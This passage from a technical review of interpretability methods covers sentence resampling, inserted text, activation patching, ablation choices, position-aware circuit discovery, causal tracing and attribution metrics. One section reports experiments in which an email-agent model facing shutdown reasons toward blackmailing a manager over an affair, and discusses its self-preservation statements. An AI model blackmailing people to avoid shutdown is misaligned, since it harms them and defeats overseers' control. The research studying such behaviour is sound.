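which is zero if both versions lead to the same mix of answers. The condition $T_i\not\approx S_i$ leaves out runs in which the model wrote nearly the same sentence again.

They used one correct and one incorrect attempt at each of ten maths problems that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model solved between a quarter and three quarters of the time. The 20 attempts averaged 144 sentences, and the team ran 100 continuations per sentence. With forced answers, the sentences rated most important were those containing calculations, whereas with resampling they were those in which the model planned or expressed doubt, such as when it backtracked on an earlier step.

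One problem asked how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. The model was heading for the wrong answer, 20, until sentence 13, where it set out to convert the number to decimal, which led to the correct answer, 19. With resampling, accuracy rises sharply at sentence 13. Forcing an answer at that point doesn't show this rise, because the model hasn't done the conversion yet.

Both scores can be right, since a forced answer measures what the model can answer at that point, while resampling measures how the sentence affects what the model goes on to write. Resampling is better suited to explaining the answer the model eventually gave. Bogdan and colleagues also blocked later tokens from attending to one sentence at a time while leaving the text unchanged. The links this found between sentences correlated with those found by resampling at only 0.20 on average, and at 0.34 for sentences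 fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected, because blocking attention measures direct effects and resampling also includes indirect ones.

Resampling has its own confound when a study limits how much the model may write. A later cut leaves less work, so a solution can suddenly fit within the limit even if the last sentence before the cut added nothing special. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, cut two small models' reasoning on 89 maths problems at various points and allowed 1,024 further reasoning tokens. As a control, the models also started from scratch with the same total number of tokens. Only one of the 178 combinations of model and problem met the criteria for a sudden gain that a fresh start couldn't provide.

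The earlier reasoning still has some value. In the nine long attempts where Bulut could match the totals exactly, continuing beat starting again every time, by a median of 31 percentage points. A fresh start usually caught up when given a larger budget, so the existing text mainly saved tokens.

### Why can foreign text mislead?

An autoregressive model computes the same next-token probabilities from the same tokens, whether it generated them or a researcher typed them. But researchers usually type sentences the model would rarely write at that point. The effect of such a sentence is real, but researchers may learn little from it about the sentences the model does write, and the model may respond to the odd wording as well as the meaning.

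*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) measured one such response. Chat models' next-token entropy was higher on another model's text than on their own, three to four times as high in the main comparison. When several models answered the same 20 prompts, the gap was close to zero for models with about 2 billion parameters and 0.1 to 0.4 nats for those with about 70 billion. A base model showed no gap. Inserting a sentence can therefore raise a large chat model's entropy whatever the sentence means, which is a good reason to include a neutral insertion as a control.

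Macar and colleagues made the most direct comparison between foreign and resampled sentences. In their scenarios, a model working as an email agent learns that a manager plans to shut it down and is having an affair. They inserted sentences expressing, for example, doubt or ethical concerns into reasoning that led to blackmail or whistleblowing. The foreign sentences were written by hand, by another model, or by the same model in a different context. For the resampled sentences, they had the model write many candidates at the insertion point and kept those with the intended meaning. They repeated the test on maths problems. The table shows how often the model ignored the sentence and how often it changed the plan in the next 128 characters; otherwise, it acknowledged the sentence and carried on.

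| Inserted sentence | Blackmail: ignored / plan changed | Whistleblowing: ignored / plan changed | Maths: ignored / plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% / 64.7% | 14.0% / 78.5% | 9.2% / 64.7% |
| Another model | 26.1% / 64.2% | 25.7% / 70.5% | 24.2% / 49.9% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% / 62.0% | 17.8% / 77.8% | 22.5% / 48.6% |
| Resampled | 11.4% / 67.4% | 7.1% / 87.4% | 32.3% / 55.1% |

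In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored resampled sentences less than half as often as the others, but the resampled ones changed its immediate plan only slightly more often. The difference in the final decision was larger. Foreign sentences mostly left the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing almost unchanged, while some resampled ones lowered them by up to 100%. On the maths problems, handwritten sentences changed the plan more often than resampled ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in maths depend less on context.

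How well an inserted sentence fits the surrounding text probably matters more than whether the model wrote it. Sentences the same model wrote in another context did no better than handwritten ones. In the published examples, a typical handwritten insertion is "Actually, I'm not sure about this", while a resampled one, "However, that's speculative", responds to the guess just before it. A handwritten sentence that addressed the same guess might work equally well, but the study didn't test this.

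Inserted sentences that the model didn't write can still have a strong effect. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) added one sentence that named a different action as the correct move, then forced the model to act at once. The model switched to the named action in every case where it had given its eventual choice a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases where that probability was at least 0.95. The blackmail experiment let the model continue reasoning, which could reverse the sentence's effect, and most of its insertions expressed a general doubt instead of naming an action. Either difference could explain the contrast between the results. Running the same insertion with and without further reasoning would separate the two explanations.

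A researcher can't rely on the model to point out an edit. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) warned four open models that someone might have changed their reasoning, but the models detected changes only slightly better than chance. When told that there had been an edit, they located an irrelevant inserted step 42.5% to 89.5% of the time, but a deleted or paraphrased step in only a few per cent of cases. An edit that the model doesn't report can still affect the model. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found that models often drift back to their usual position after inserted text without mentioning that they didn't write it.

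Edits can also change how much the model writes next. *Why Pay for Long Reasoning When Rewrite Do Trick?* (2026) replaced agents' earlier reasoning with a compact version, and their later reasoning became shorter by a median of 32%. A paraphrase that loses no information could therefore still lower accuracy by shortening the reasoning that follows.

### What if the model writes the deleted idea again?

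Suppose a researcher deletes "I could threaten to expose the affair" and lets the model continue. The model may generate the same idea again two sentences later. If it does, the answer stays the same and the deleted sentence looks unimportant, even though the idea may have determined the answer.

Macar and colleagues therefore measure an idea's resilience, the number of times they have to resample before it stops reappearing. They then compute importance using only the runs in which nothing similar appears later. All types of sentence in the blackmail reasoning looked about equally important under the ordinary score, but plans stood out under the stricter one, while statements about self-preservation had almost no effect (a divergence of 0.001 to 0.003) and stopped reappearing after one to four resamples.

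The result for self-preservation is fairly persuasive, since inserting sentences about it also changed little. The result for plans has a selection problem. If something else in a run has already made blackmail unlikely, the model is also unlikely to write a blackmail plan, so keeping only the runs without a plan favors runs that were already unlikely to end in blackmail. This would make the plan look important even if writing it had no effect.

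When an agent searches for information, deleted content can also return because a later search finds it again. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) removes one of the ten documents that a search returned, keeps everything before that step and lets the agent continue. It finds that a document's usefulness judged in isolation doesn't predict its effect on the whole run. The paper attributes any later difference to the missing document alone, which is justified only if the agent would otherwise repeat its run exactly. If the agent samples its words at random, the researcher also needs repeated runs with the document left in, to measure how much the outcome varies by chance.

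## Do activation patching and circuit discovery depend on token positions?

Editing the text changes every state after the edit, so it can show that a word matters but not which part of the model carries its effect. Activation patching narrows the search by copying one internal state at a time from one run into another. The researcher has to pick a position for each copy, so the result depends on how the tokens of the two prompts line up.

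### Two prompts that match token by token

Suppose each word is one token. "Beats Music is owned by" should lead to "Apple", and "Marvel Studios is owned by" to "Disney". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the usual procedure, which takes three runs. The model first processes the Beats prompt while the software stores its states. It then processes the Marvel prompt normally. In the third run it processes the Marvel prompt again, but the software overwrites the state at position $i$ after layer $\ell$ with the stored one. With $x$ for the Beats prompt and $x'$ for the Marvel prompt, the patching effect is

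$$\text{effect}_{i,\ell}=f\bigl(x'\text{ with }h_i^{(\ell)}\text{ from }x\bigr)-f(x')$$

Here $f$ is often the logit difference, the model's raw score for "Apple" minus its raw score for "Disney".

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that copying a clean state into the changed run tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the answer, while copying a changed state into the clean run tests whether the clean state is necessary for that answer. If two heads each carry the name on their own, each can pass the first test and fail the second.

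Patching activations at positions before the first token that differs between the two prompts has no effect, because the causal mask makes those activations identical in both runs. An effect larger than rounding error there points to a mistake in the code.

Now suppose the researcher uses "YouTube is owned by" as the changed prompt, which is one token shorter.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
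| Clean prompt | Beats | Music | is | owned | by |
| Changed prompt | YouTube | is | owned | by | – |

A patch at position 2 replaces the state of "is" with the state of "Music". A patch at position 4 puts the state of "owned" where the model makes its prediction, so patching the last layer there would probably make the model predict "by". The researcher would conclude that this position does nothing to restore "Apple", even though the same patch restores the answer completely when the prompts are matched.

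Counting positions from the end aligns "is owned by" in the two prompts, but each copied state then comes from one position later than its destination. In a model with absolute embeddings, the state carries the wrong position information. "Beats" also has no matching token in the other prompt. Zhang and Nanda therefore replace words only with similar words of the same token length. If no such words exist, they suggest adding random noise to the embeddings, which leaves the number of tokens unchanged.

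### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its output. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros, and mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of prompts. Resample ablation uses the component's output from another prompt, which makes it a form of activation patching. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, point out that mean and resample ablation remove only the information that varies between the prompts and keep what the prompts have in common.

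What counts as common depends on how the researcher takes the mean. With $N$ prompts of $T$ tokens, there are two options:

$$\bar h_i=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}h_i^{(n)}\qquad\text{or}\qquad \bar h=\frac1{NT}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{T}h_i^{(n)}$$

Mean ablation can replace a head's output with a separate mean for each position or with one mean pooled over all positions. Suppose a head outputs 15 at the last position of every 15-token prompt and 0 everywhere else. Its pooled mean is 1, so ablating with that mean adds 1 at each of the first fourteen positions and reduces the last from 15 to 1. Ablating with the per-position mean changes nothing. The same head can therefore look essential with the pooled mean and useless with the per-position mean. A pooled mean can also include the outlier activations at the first token.

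Miller and colleagues found a similar conflict in a tiny transformer whose algorithm is known because its weights come from a compiled program. At each position, the model outputs the share of letters so far that are "x". One connection carries only position information, which is the same for every input. Resample ablation replaces that information with an identical copy, so the connection seems unnecessary. Zero ablation destroys the information, as would a mean pooled across positions, because every position would get the same vector. An earlier study had tested three automatic search methods on this model using resample ablation, but the answer key was based on zero ablation, and all three seemed to fail in part. All three scored perfectly against an answer key based on resample ablation.

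In trained models, the choice of replacement value sometimes matters and sometimes doesn't. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) searched GPT-2 small for backup heads, which take over when other heads stop working. Ranking heads by removing them one at a time gave an AUC of 0.603 with zero ablation, 0.691 with resampling and 0.753 with means, while the paper's own method stayed between 0.941 and 0.974. The means and resampled values were both pooled across all positions, so the comparison doesn't test per-position values.

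*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model that learns from examples in its prompt to make every sum one too high. Removing a few heads returned it to ordinary addition, whether the researchers replaced the heads' outputs with zeros, means from the final "=" or values fitted to each example. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) acknowledges the criticism that mean ablation can produce unnatural states and remove variation the model needs, but defends the method because it finds more complete circuits than activation patching.

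### What does adding up scores over positions hide?

A circuit is a small part of a model that accounts for most of its performance on one task. To find one, researchers treat attention heads and feed-forward networks as nodes in a graph, with an edge wherever one node takes another's output as input, and score the edges. Automatic methods usually give each edge a single score for the whole prompt. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) shows two ways this goes wrong. The scores below are invented.

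| Edge | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Sum | Sum of sizes | Largest size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +6 | −5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 11 | 6 |
| B | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | +3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Edge A has the strongest effects but comes last in the plain sum because its positive and negative effects cancel out. Summing the absolute values fixes this, but it still ranks B, which is weak at every position, above C, which is strong at one.

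Haklay and colleagues measured both problems in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. A typical prompt opens with "When Mary and John went to the store" and ends with "John gave a drink to", so the model should continue with "Mary". To measure cancellation, they compared edge rankings based on the plain sum of scores over positions with rankings based on the sum of absolute scores. To measure inflated scores, they compared the sum of absolute scores with the largest absolute score. As a control, they applied the same rule to three subsets of the data.

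| Edges compared | Cancellation: edges that differ | Control | Inflation: edges that differ | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 17.1% | 3.9% | 17.5% | 3.6% |
| Top 5% | 13.4% | 2.4% | 14.6% | 2.1% |
| Top 10% | 12.1% | 2.3% | 12.4% | 2.2% |

The differences are largest among the top edges, which are the ones a small circuit would contain. They show that the rule matters, but not that the summed score is always wrong. If a researcher removes edge A at every position at once, its effects roughly cancel, and 1 is a fair estimate of the total change. Similarly, B's small effects may add up to a real one. But A's small total doesn't mean that A has no effect at individual positions.

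### A position-aware search

Patching every edge separately takes one run per edge. Edge attribution patching, the method that Haklay and colleagues build on, estimates all the effects from a few runs. If $z_u$ is the output of node $u$ on the original prompt, $z_u^*$ its output on the changed prompt and $M$ the measure of performance, the score of the edge from $u$ to $v$ is

$$g(u,v)\approx(z_u^*-z_u)^{\top}\,\nabla_v M(x)$$

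This works only if $u$ and $v$ are at the same position. Attention is what moves information between positions, so the new method adds edges for it. When a head at position 3 reads position 1, it uses the key and value from position 1 and the query from position 3. The method replaces one of these three vectors with its counterpart from the changed prompt, recomputes the head's output at position 3 exactly, and multiplies the difference by the gradient at that output:

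$$g\approx(z_{h_3}^*-z_{h_3})^{\top}\,\nabla_{z_{h_3}}M(x)$$

It then builds the circuit backwards from the prediction, each time adding the highest-scoring edge that leads into the part already built. Treating token positions separately makes the search much larger. *Beyond Patching* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small has 10,000 edges, to the nearest power of ten, when positions are not separated. On the indirect-object prompts, Haklay and colleagues count about 593,000 edges in GPT-2 small with separate positions, and 25.7 million in Llama-3-8B.

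Averaging a position's scores over prompts only works if that position has the same role in all of them. For prompts of different lengths, the method uses a schema, which divides each prompt into labelled spans. "War" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another both belong to the span "Subject". The method adds up the edge scores within each span, averages these sums over the prompts and searches for a circuit between spans.

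A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, can write the schema and apply it. It does better if it also gets a list of the tokens with high gradient × input scores. On a task about dates, the model put all four digits of a year in one span when it didn't have this list. With the list, the model separated the first two digits from the last two, as in the human schema, and small circuits became more faithful. Gradient scores have the position bias described earlier, but here they only influence where one span ends and the next begins.

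Haklay and colleagues measured a circuit's faithfulness by how often its top prediction matched the full model's. On prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", position-aware circuits in GPT-2 small were about as faithful as ordinary ones but had orders of magnitude fewer edges. Position-aware circuits also reached high faithfulness at much smaller sizes on the indirect-object task in both GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B, and on a gender-bias test in Llama-3-8B. Schemas written with the gradient list did about as well as human-written ones.

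The circuits are smaller partly by definition, because an ordinary circuit has to keep an edge at every position even if the edge matters at only one position of a 12-token prompt. Scores can also still cancel, since the method adds signed scores within each span and averages signed scores over prompts. With the automatic schemas, the share of prompts with a valid division ranged from 48% to 100% over three attempts per setting, and the main results use the best attempt.

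A schema also requires every prompt to have the same spans in the same order. "When Mary and John went … John gave" and "When John and Mary went … John gave" have the same length, but the repeated name comes second in one and first in the other, so the team had to treat them as two datasets. The date prompts did not work on Llama-3-8B, whose tokeniser splits a year into a three-digit token and a one-digit token. The model got none of the prompts right.

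### How far do faithfulness scores move?

A circuit's faithfulness score depends on the test as well as the circuit. In 2023, Kevin Wang and colleagues published a circuit for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. They identified both the heads and the positions where those heads matter, such as the second "John". To test the circuit, they replaced everything outside it with per-position means from prompts with three unrelated names. The circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference.

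Miller and colleagues repeated the test in 2024 with small changes. Cutting edges instead of whole heads raised the score substantially, to a median well above 100% when they took the circuit's token positions into account. Ignoring the positions consistently lowered the score. Replacing activations with resampled ones instead of means also lowered it, although the effect of resampling was statistically significant only for whole heads. The target is 100% and a circuit can overshoot it, so a lower score isn't always worse.

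Scores also rose with the number of prompts used to compute the means. They varied far more across individual prompts than the average suggested, and a few were in the tens of thousands of per cent. This can happen when the full model's logit difference is close to zero, because the score divides by it.

Token positions also mattered for a second circuit, which completes the documentation of Python functions. Its discoverers had specified positions but tested the circuit without restricting it to them. When Miller and colleagues kept the circuit's heads active only at the specified positions, the scores were low, which suggests that important computation happens at other positions. They conclude that the ablation method partly defines the task. Under zero ablation, the indirect-object circuit must work out both that the next word should be a name and which name it should be, but mean ablation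 already supplies the information that a name comes next.

Later work supports the general warning more than the specific result about positions. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) measures how its results differ between removal and two directions of patching, instead of assuming that one circuit fits all three. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They found that a common testing shortcut, which keeps all the outgoing edges of each component in the circuit instead of only the edges the search selected, raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

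Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that circuits with different edges usually did the same computation. In all models above 70 million parameters, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. Their study didn't separate token positions, so we don't know whether position-aware circuits are equally interchangeable. Until someone tests this, a smaller position-aware circuit is better evidence that its edges are enough than that the model uses only those edges.

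### Why is the last token of a name important?

The most influential patching result concerns how models recall facts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced a version of patching called causal tracing. They gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added strong noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens. The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5% across 1,000 facts. They then restored one clean hidden state at a time.

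Restoring the last position in the upper layers helped, as expected. There was also a surprising second peak in recovery at the last token of the subject, here "Needle", in the middle layers. Restoring a single state there recovered 8.7 of the 18.6 percentage points lost. Restoring ten layers of feed-forward networks at that token recovered 6.6 points, while restoring ten layers of attention recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues proposed that these feed-forward networks store facts about the subject.

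The causal mask predicts part of this without any theory of memory:

| Restored state | What it can contain |
|---|---|
| "Space", any layer | "Space" and the word before it |
| "Needle", before any attention | "Needle" alone |
| "Needle", after it has attended to "Space" | the whole name |
| "is", "in" or "downtown", after attention | whatever that position has read of the name |

Neither "Space" nor "Needle" alone identifies the building. "Needle" is the first position that can hold both words, and only after attention has brought in "Space". Restoring the state at "Needle" should therefore help more than restoring it at "Space", and more in the middle layers than at the start. But the causal mask doesn't explain why the effect fades at "is" and "in", which can also hold the whole name, or why feed-forward networks matter more than attention.

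The exceptions fit this account. For "Windows Media Player", the first word is enough to identify Microsoft, and Meng and colleagues found the decisive states at "Windows". The model's prediction that "Mitsubishi Electric" is headquartered in Tokyo didn't depend on "Electric". When the researchers also added noise to the token after the name, the peak stayed on the name, which rules out the simpler explanation that the peak merely marks the last noisy token.

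The same reasoning applies to interpreting peaks in attention. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* takes strong effects from early attention layers at the last subject token as a sign that Qwen models store facts there. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) reported a similar early peak in GPT-J and suggested that attention was combining the parts of the name. The restoration test can't distinguish these explanations, because a model that fails to assemble the name also fails to recall the fact.

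### Noise and word replacement give different answers

Zhang and Nanda repeated the tracing in GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of matched prompts, once adding noise to the subject and once replacing it with another subject of the same length. The feed-forward networks at the last subject token had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was hardly visible with replacement. Across different window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement.

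The position of the effect also depended on the measure. The table gives the total effect at the last subject token divided by the effect at the subject's middle tokens.

| Change to the subject | Measured by probability | Measured by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Word replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With noise as the corruption and logit difference as the metric, the last token mattered less than the middle ones. Restoring several layers at once sharpened the peak further. In the original set-up, the peak was 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the single-layer effects.

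Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the model into states it never has on real text. Their evidence is from the indirect-object task, where three heads copy a name to the output. On clean prompts, these heads put 58% of their attention on the right name. With noise on the repeated name, they put 26% on one name and 21% on the other. Restoring the heads that normally direct them then recovers only about half of the logit difference. After word replacement, restoring the same heads recovers all of it. This supports replacement as the default, but noise doesn't always exaggerate, since replacement gave the sharper peak on some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J.

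The choice of token to change can matter as much as the type of change. Altering only the repeated name revealed just one of the three copying heads in most tests, while altering the first mention of each name revealed all three in almost every test.

### Causal tracing without a causal mask

The peak at the last subject token also appears in models without a causal mask, which suggests that the mask isn't the whole reason for it. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) compared LLaDA-8B with Llama-3-8B, and Dream-7B with Qwen2.5-7B. LLaDA and Dream read in both directions and generate text by filling in masked tokens. Both had the same peak as the autoregressive models, in the early to middle feed-forward networks.

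However, LLaDA's peak was only 18% to 57% as high as Llama's, and Dream's was only 41% to 72% as high as Qwen's, among facts that both models in a pair knew with similar confidence. Another model, DiffuGPT, peaked at the first subject token. These results are roughly what we would expect if the causal mask strengthens the concentration on the last token but isn't its only cause.

The comparison can't show how much the mask contributes. Dream and DiffuGPT were initialized with the weights of autoregressive models and may have retained some of their behavior. LLaDA is better evidence because it was trained from scratch, but it differs from Llama in its training objective as well as its mask. Park and Jo also used noise, so the heights of the peaks may be different with word replacement.

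Editing is a separate but weak check on where a model stores facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that the layers that matter most in tracing need not be the best ones to edit. Park and Jo found that ranking layers by tracing and by editing gave a correlation of 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream.

*Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) studied facts that depend on a date in four open models and found two routes to the answer. In one, the date changes the state at the last subject token. In the other, information about the date goes directly to the final position. The models used both routes for most questions, and the contributions added up. The causal mask allows the first route only if the date comes before the subject, so experiments that always put the date after the subject could find only the second.

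## Which published findings are affected?

A flawed method can still give a correct result, so the flaw alone isn't enough to reject a study that used it. The findings here are therefore sorted into three groups. A finding has "changed" if researchers reanalysed the question and got a different result. It is "not re-run" if the flaw applies but nobody has repeated the study without it, so the flaw may have affected the result a lot or not at all. It "avoids the flaw" if the study's design rules the problem out.

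| Findings | Grade | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Rankings of attribution methods by Soft-NC and Soft-NS, two measures of faithfulness | changed | the methods kept different numbers of words |
| Rankings by deletion or unknown tokens in general-purpose models | changed | Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh got other rankings with other replacements |
| Attention-only rollout as a measure of influence | changed | it doesn't match the effect of gradients or blanked-out tokens |
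| Circuits from searches that pool token positions | changed | separating positions changes which edges rank highest |
| Height of the causal-tracing peak at a subject's last token | changed | the peak shrinks with word replacement |
| Attention heatmaps over images | changed in four models | the most-attended patch was a sink |
| Agreement with leave-one-out scores | not re-run | the reference scores come from removing tokens |
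| Gains of new attribution methods on masked or blanked text | not re-run | the tests use the perturbations in doubt |
| Faithfulness tests that hide tokens and keep their positions | avoids the position shift | no remaining token moves |
| Large drops from attention knockout | avoids the flaw | leftover copies can only make a drop smaller |

### Soft-NC and Soft-NS

Zhao and Shan's ReAGent beat seven other attribution methods on two measures, Soft-NC and Soft-NS. These are versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency that use the attribution scores as probabilities. If a word has a score of 0.7, Soft-NS keeps its embedding 70% of the time and sets it to zero otherwise:

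$$x'_i=e_i\,x_i,\qquad e_i\sim\text{Bernoulli}(s_i)$$

Soft-NC does the opposite and removes the word 70% of the time. Let $D$ be the distance between the model's next-token probabilities on the damaged text and on the intact text, and $D_0$ the same distance when every embedding is zero. Then

$$\text{Soft-NS}=\frac{\max(0,\,D_0-D_{\text{keep}})}{D_0},\qquad \text{Soft-NC}=\frac{D_{\text{remove}}}{D_0}$$

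An attribution method can do better on both Soft-NS and Soft-NC just by giving every word a higher score, because Soft-NS then keeps more of the text and Soft-NC removes more of it.

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) counts the words. The table shows its results on IMDB film reviews. Grad-ELLM, the paper's own method, combines gradients with attention, and Value Zeroing sets one token's value vectors to zero at a time. The original scores are for Llama-3.1-8B, and the corrected ones cover both Llama and Mistral-7B.

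| Method | Words kept | Original Soft-NS | Corrected Soft-NS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.481–0.590 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 | 0.401–0.551 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.463–0.585 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 | 0.482–0.574 |
| Plain gradients | 21 | 0.087 | 0.479–0.568 |
| Input × gradient | 19 | 0.086 | 0.484–0.570 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.495–0.603 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.526–0.592 |

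Random scores came second under the original Soft-NS. The correction puts them last in both models and moves attention and Value Zeroing from the bottom two places to the top two. The case against Soft-NC is weaker. Random scores got 0.005 on it, the same as integrated gradients, although the random scores involved more than four times as many words.

The correction raises every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average equals a target $\pi$:

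$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m s_i^{\alpha}=\pi$$

Two words with scores of 0.81 and 0.25 have an average score of 0.53. Setting $\alpha=\tfrac12$ changes the scores to 0.9 and 0.5, which raises the average to 0.70 without changing their order. Huang and Chan repeated the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and took the area under the resulting curve, so all methods kept the same expected number of words.

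No method was consistently best on the corrected Soft-NS across the five datasets. On each model, all the attribution methods except ReAGent scored within 0.02 of one another. ReAGent came second to last on both models, ahead of only random scores. This doesn't overturn Zhao and Shan's result, because Zhao and Shan used older GPT and OPT models, and Huang and Chan reduced ReAGent's search to save time. But the original ranking isn't reliable evidence about current models.

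Grad-ELLM had the best average on the corrected Soft-NC, but its lead is fragile. On one of the two models, the lead comes entirely from BoolQ, a yes/no question dataset where scores ranged from 1.56 to 2.40. No score on the other four datasets exceeded 0.82. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM falls from first to fourth on that model, behind Value Zeroing, attention and DeepLIFT. On the other model, it led by only 0.003. Huang and Chan also picked the best-performing number of layers for Grad-ELLM to combine on each dataset and model, while most other methods ran with default settings.

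The ranking also depends on whether attention can shift when a word is blanked. When Huang and Chan fixed the attention weights at their values for the intact text, Grad-ELLM dropped to seventh of nine on Soft-NC in one model and stayed first in the other. Neither version solves the problem of unfamiliar input, because the correction equalises the number of blanked embeddings but leaves them as zero vectors, which Huang and Chan acknowledge may not resemble natural text.

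### Leave-one-out as the reference

Some studies skip these measures and compare attribution scores with the effect of removing each token in turn, which they treat as the ground truth. Any flaw in the removal method then makes that ground truth inaccurate.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to test two forms of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP passes the output's raw score back through the network, splitting it into shares that keep the same total. In attention, AttnLRP divides the score between the attention weights and the value vectors, whereas CP-LRP treats the weights as constants and gives the whole score to the values.

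The team fine-tuned BERT on two sets of film reviews and used the attention mask to hide one token at a time. They also removed many tokens in order of relevance score, once from the highest and once from the lowest. A better scoring method produces a bigger gap between the two results.

| Method | SST: correlation with leave-one-out | SST: gap | IMDB: correlation with leave-one-out | IMDB: gap |
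|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |

On SST, CP-LRP agrees with leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP does. You et al. conclude that AttnLRP's rule for the softmax, the step that turns attention scores into weights, is a major source of error. But AttnLRP has the larger gap on the same dataset, so the two standards give opposite rankings. On IMDB, leave-one-out has less than half the gap of either LRP method, a poor result for a method used as the ground truth. Redundancy could explain this, because leave-one-out can give every copy of a repeated word a score near zero.

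Hiding tokens may also favour CP-LRP. In any one layer, the immediate effect of hiding a token depends on its attention weight and value vector, the same two quantities that CP-LRP uses to assign credit. Replacing tokens with other words instead of hiding them would test whether CP-LRP still has an advantage.

Two problems from earlier sections don't arise here, because BERT has no causal mask and hiding a token doesn't move the others. The study can't show how the comparison would come out in an autoregressive model, and You et al. don't claim that it can. They list the restriction to BERT and a small network as a limitation, along with the possibility that masking makes the input unfamiliar. The finding is classified as "not re-run".

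Another of their results doesn't involve removing tokens, so the choice of replacement token can't affect it. They prove that AttnLRP can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function. For example, $y=x_1x_2x_3$ equals 24 for inputs 2, 3 and 4. LRP splits the credit for a product equally between its two factors, so the three inputs get 6, 6 and 12 if the network computes $(x_1x_2)x_3$, but 12, 6 and 6 if it computes $x_1(x_2x_3)$.

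### Methods built for autoregressive models

Three recent methods take the left-to-right design into account when they compute scores. Their evaluations are a separate matter.

*Progressive Inference* (Kariyappa, Lécué and colleagues, 2024) takes advantage of the causal mask. In a classifier built on an autoregressive model, the state at position $i$ depends only on the first $i$ tokens, so it can be used to predict the label from the text up to that point. One run on a 100-word review yields 100 predictions, and the simpler version of the method scores each word by how the prediction changes when that word is added. This is the left-to-right score from the discussion of SHAP, with almost no extra computation. However, a classifier trained to predict at the end of a text now has to predict partway through a sentence. Kariyappa and colleagues treat each prediction as an approximation to one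 with the rest of the text masked, and they note that the error can vary with position.

The more compute-intensive version runs the model on many randomly masked copies of the text and feeds all the intermediate predictions to KernelSHAP. This reintroduces unfamiliar inputs, in which "..." replaces the missing words.

The paper tests both versions on GPT-2 and Llama-2 classifiers for seven datasets. Each test starts from a fully masked text and adds words back in order of their scores. If the highest scores come first, the probability of the correct class should rise quickly. The more compute-intensive version did best on all seven datasets, by up to 10.3%. With the lowest scores first, a smaller area under the curve is better, and the paper reports a reduction of up to 57.5%. But its published figures show the area falling from 0.337 with KernelSHAP to 0.214, a reduction of 36.5%. The 57.5%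 comes from dividing the difference by the new value instead of the old one.

Both that test and the compute-intensive version's sampling mostly use heavily masked text, so that version may have done well partly because it learned how the model responds to such text. The same concern applies to KernelSHAP but not to the gradient methods in the comparison. Nobody has repeated the test with fluent replacements, so the gains count as "not re-run".

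HETA has more at stake in the choice of measure. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, combine three quantities:

$$\text{score}_i=M_i\left(\tfrac12 S_i+\tfrac12 I_i\right)$$

$M_i$ comes from an attention rollout that ends at the predicted token, weighted by the size of the value vectors. $S_i$ measures curvature, or how quickly the gradient changes with the embedding, so it can detect effects where the gradient is zero. $I_i$ is the change in the next-token probabilities when the token is masked. Because $M_i$ multiplies everything else, a token that gets almost no weight in the rollout also gets almost no credit, however large the other two terms are.

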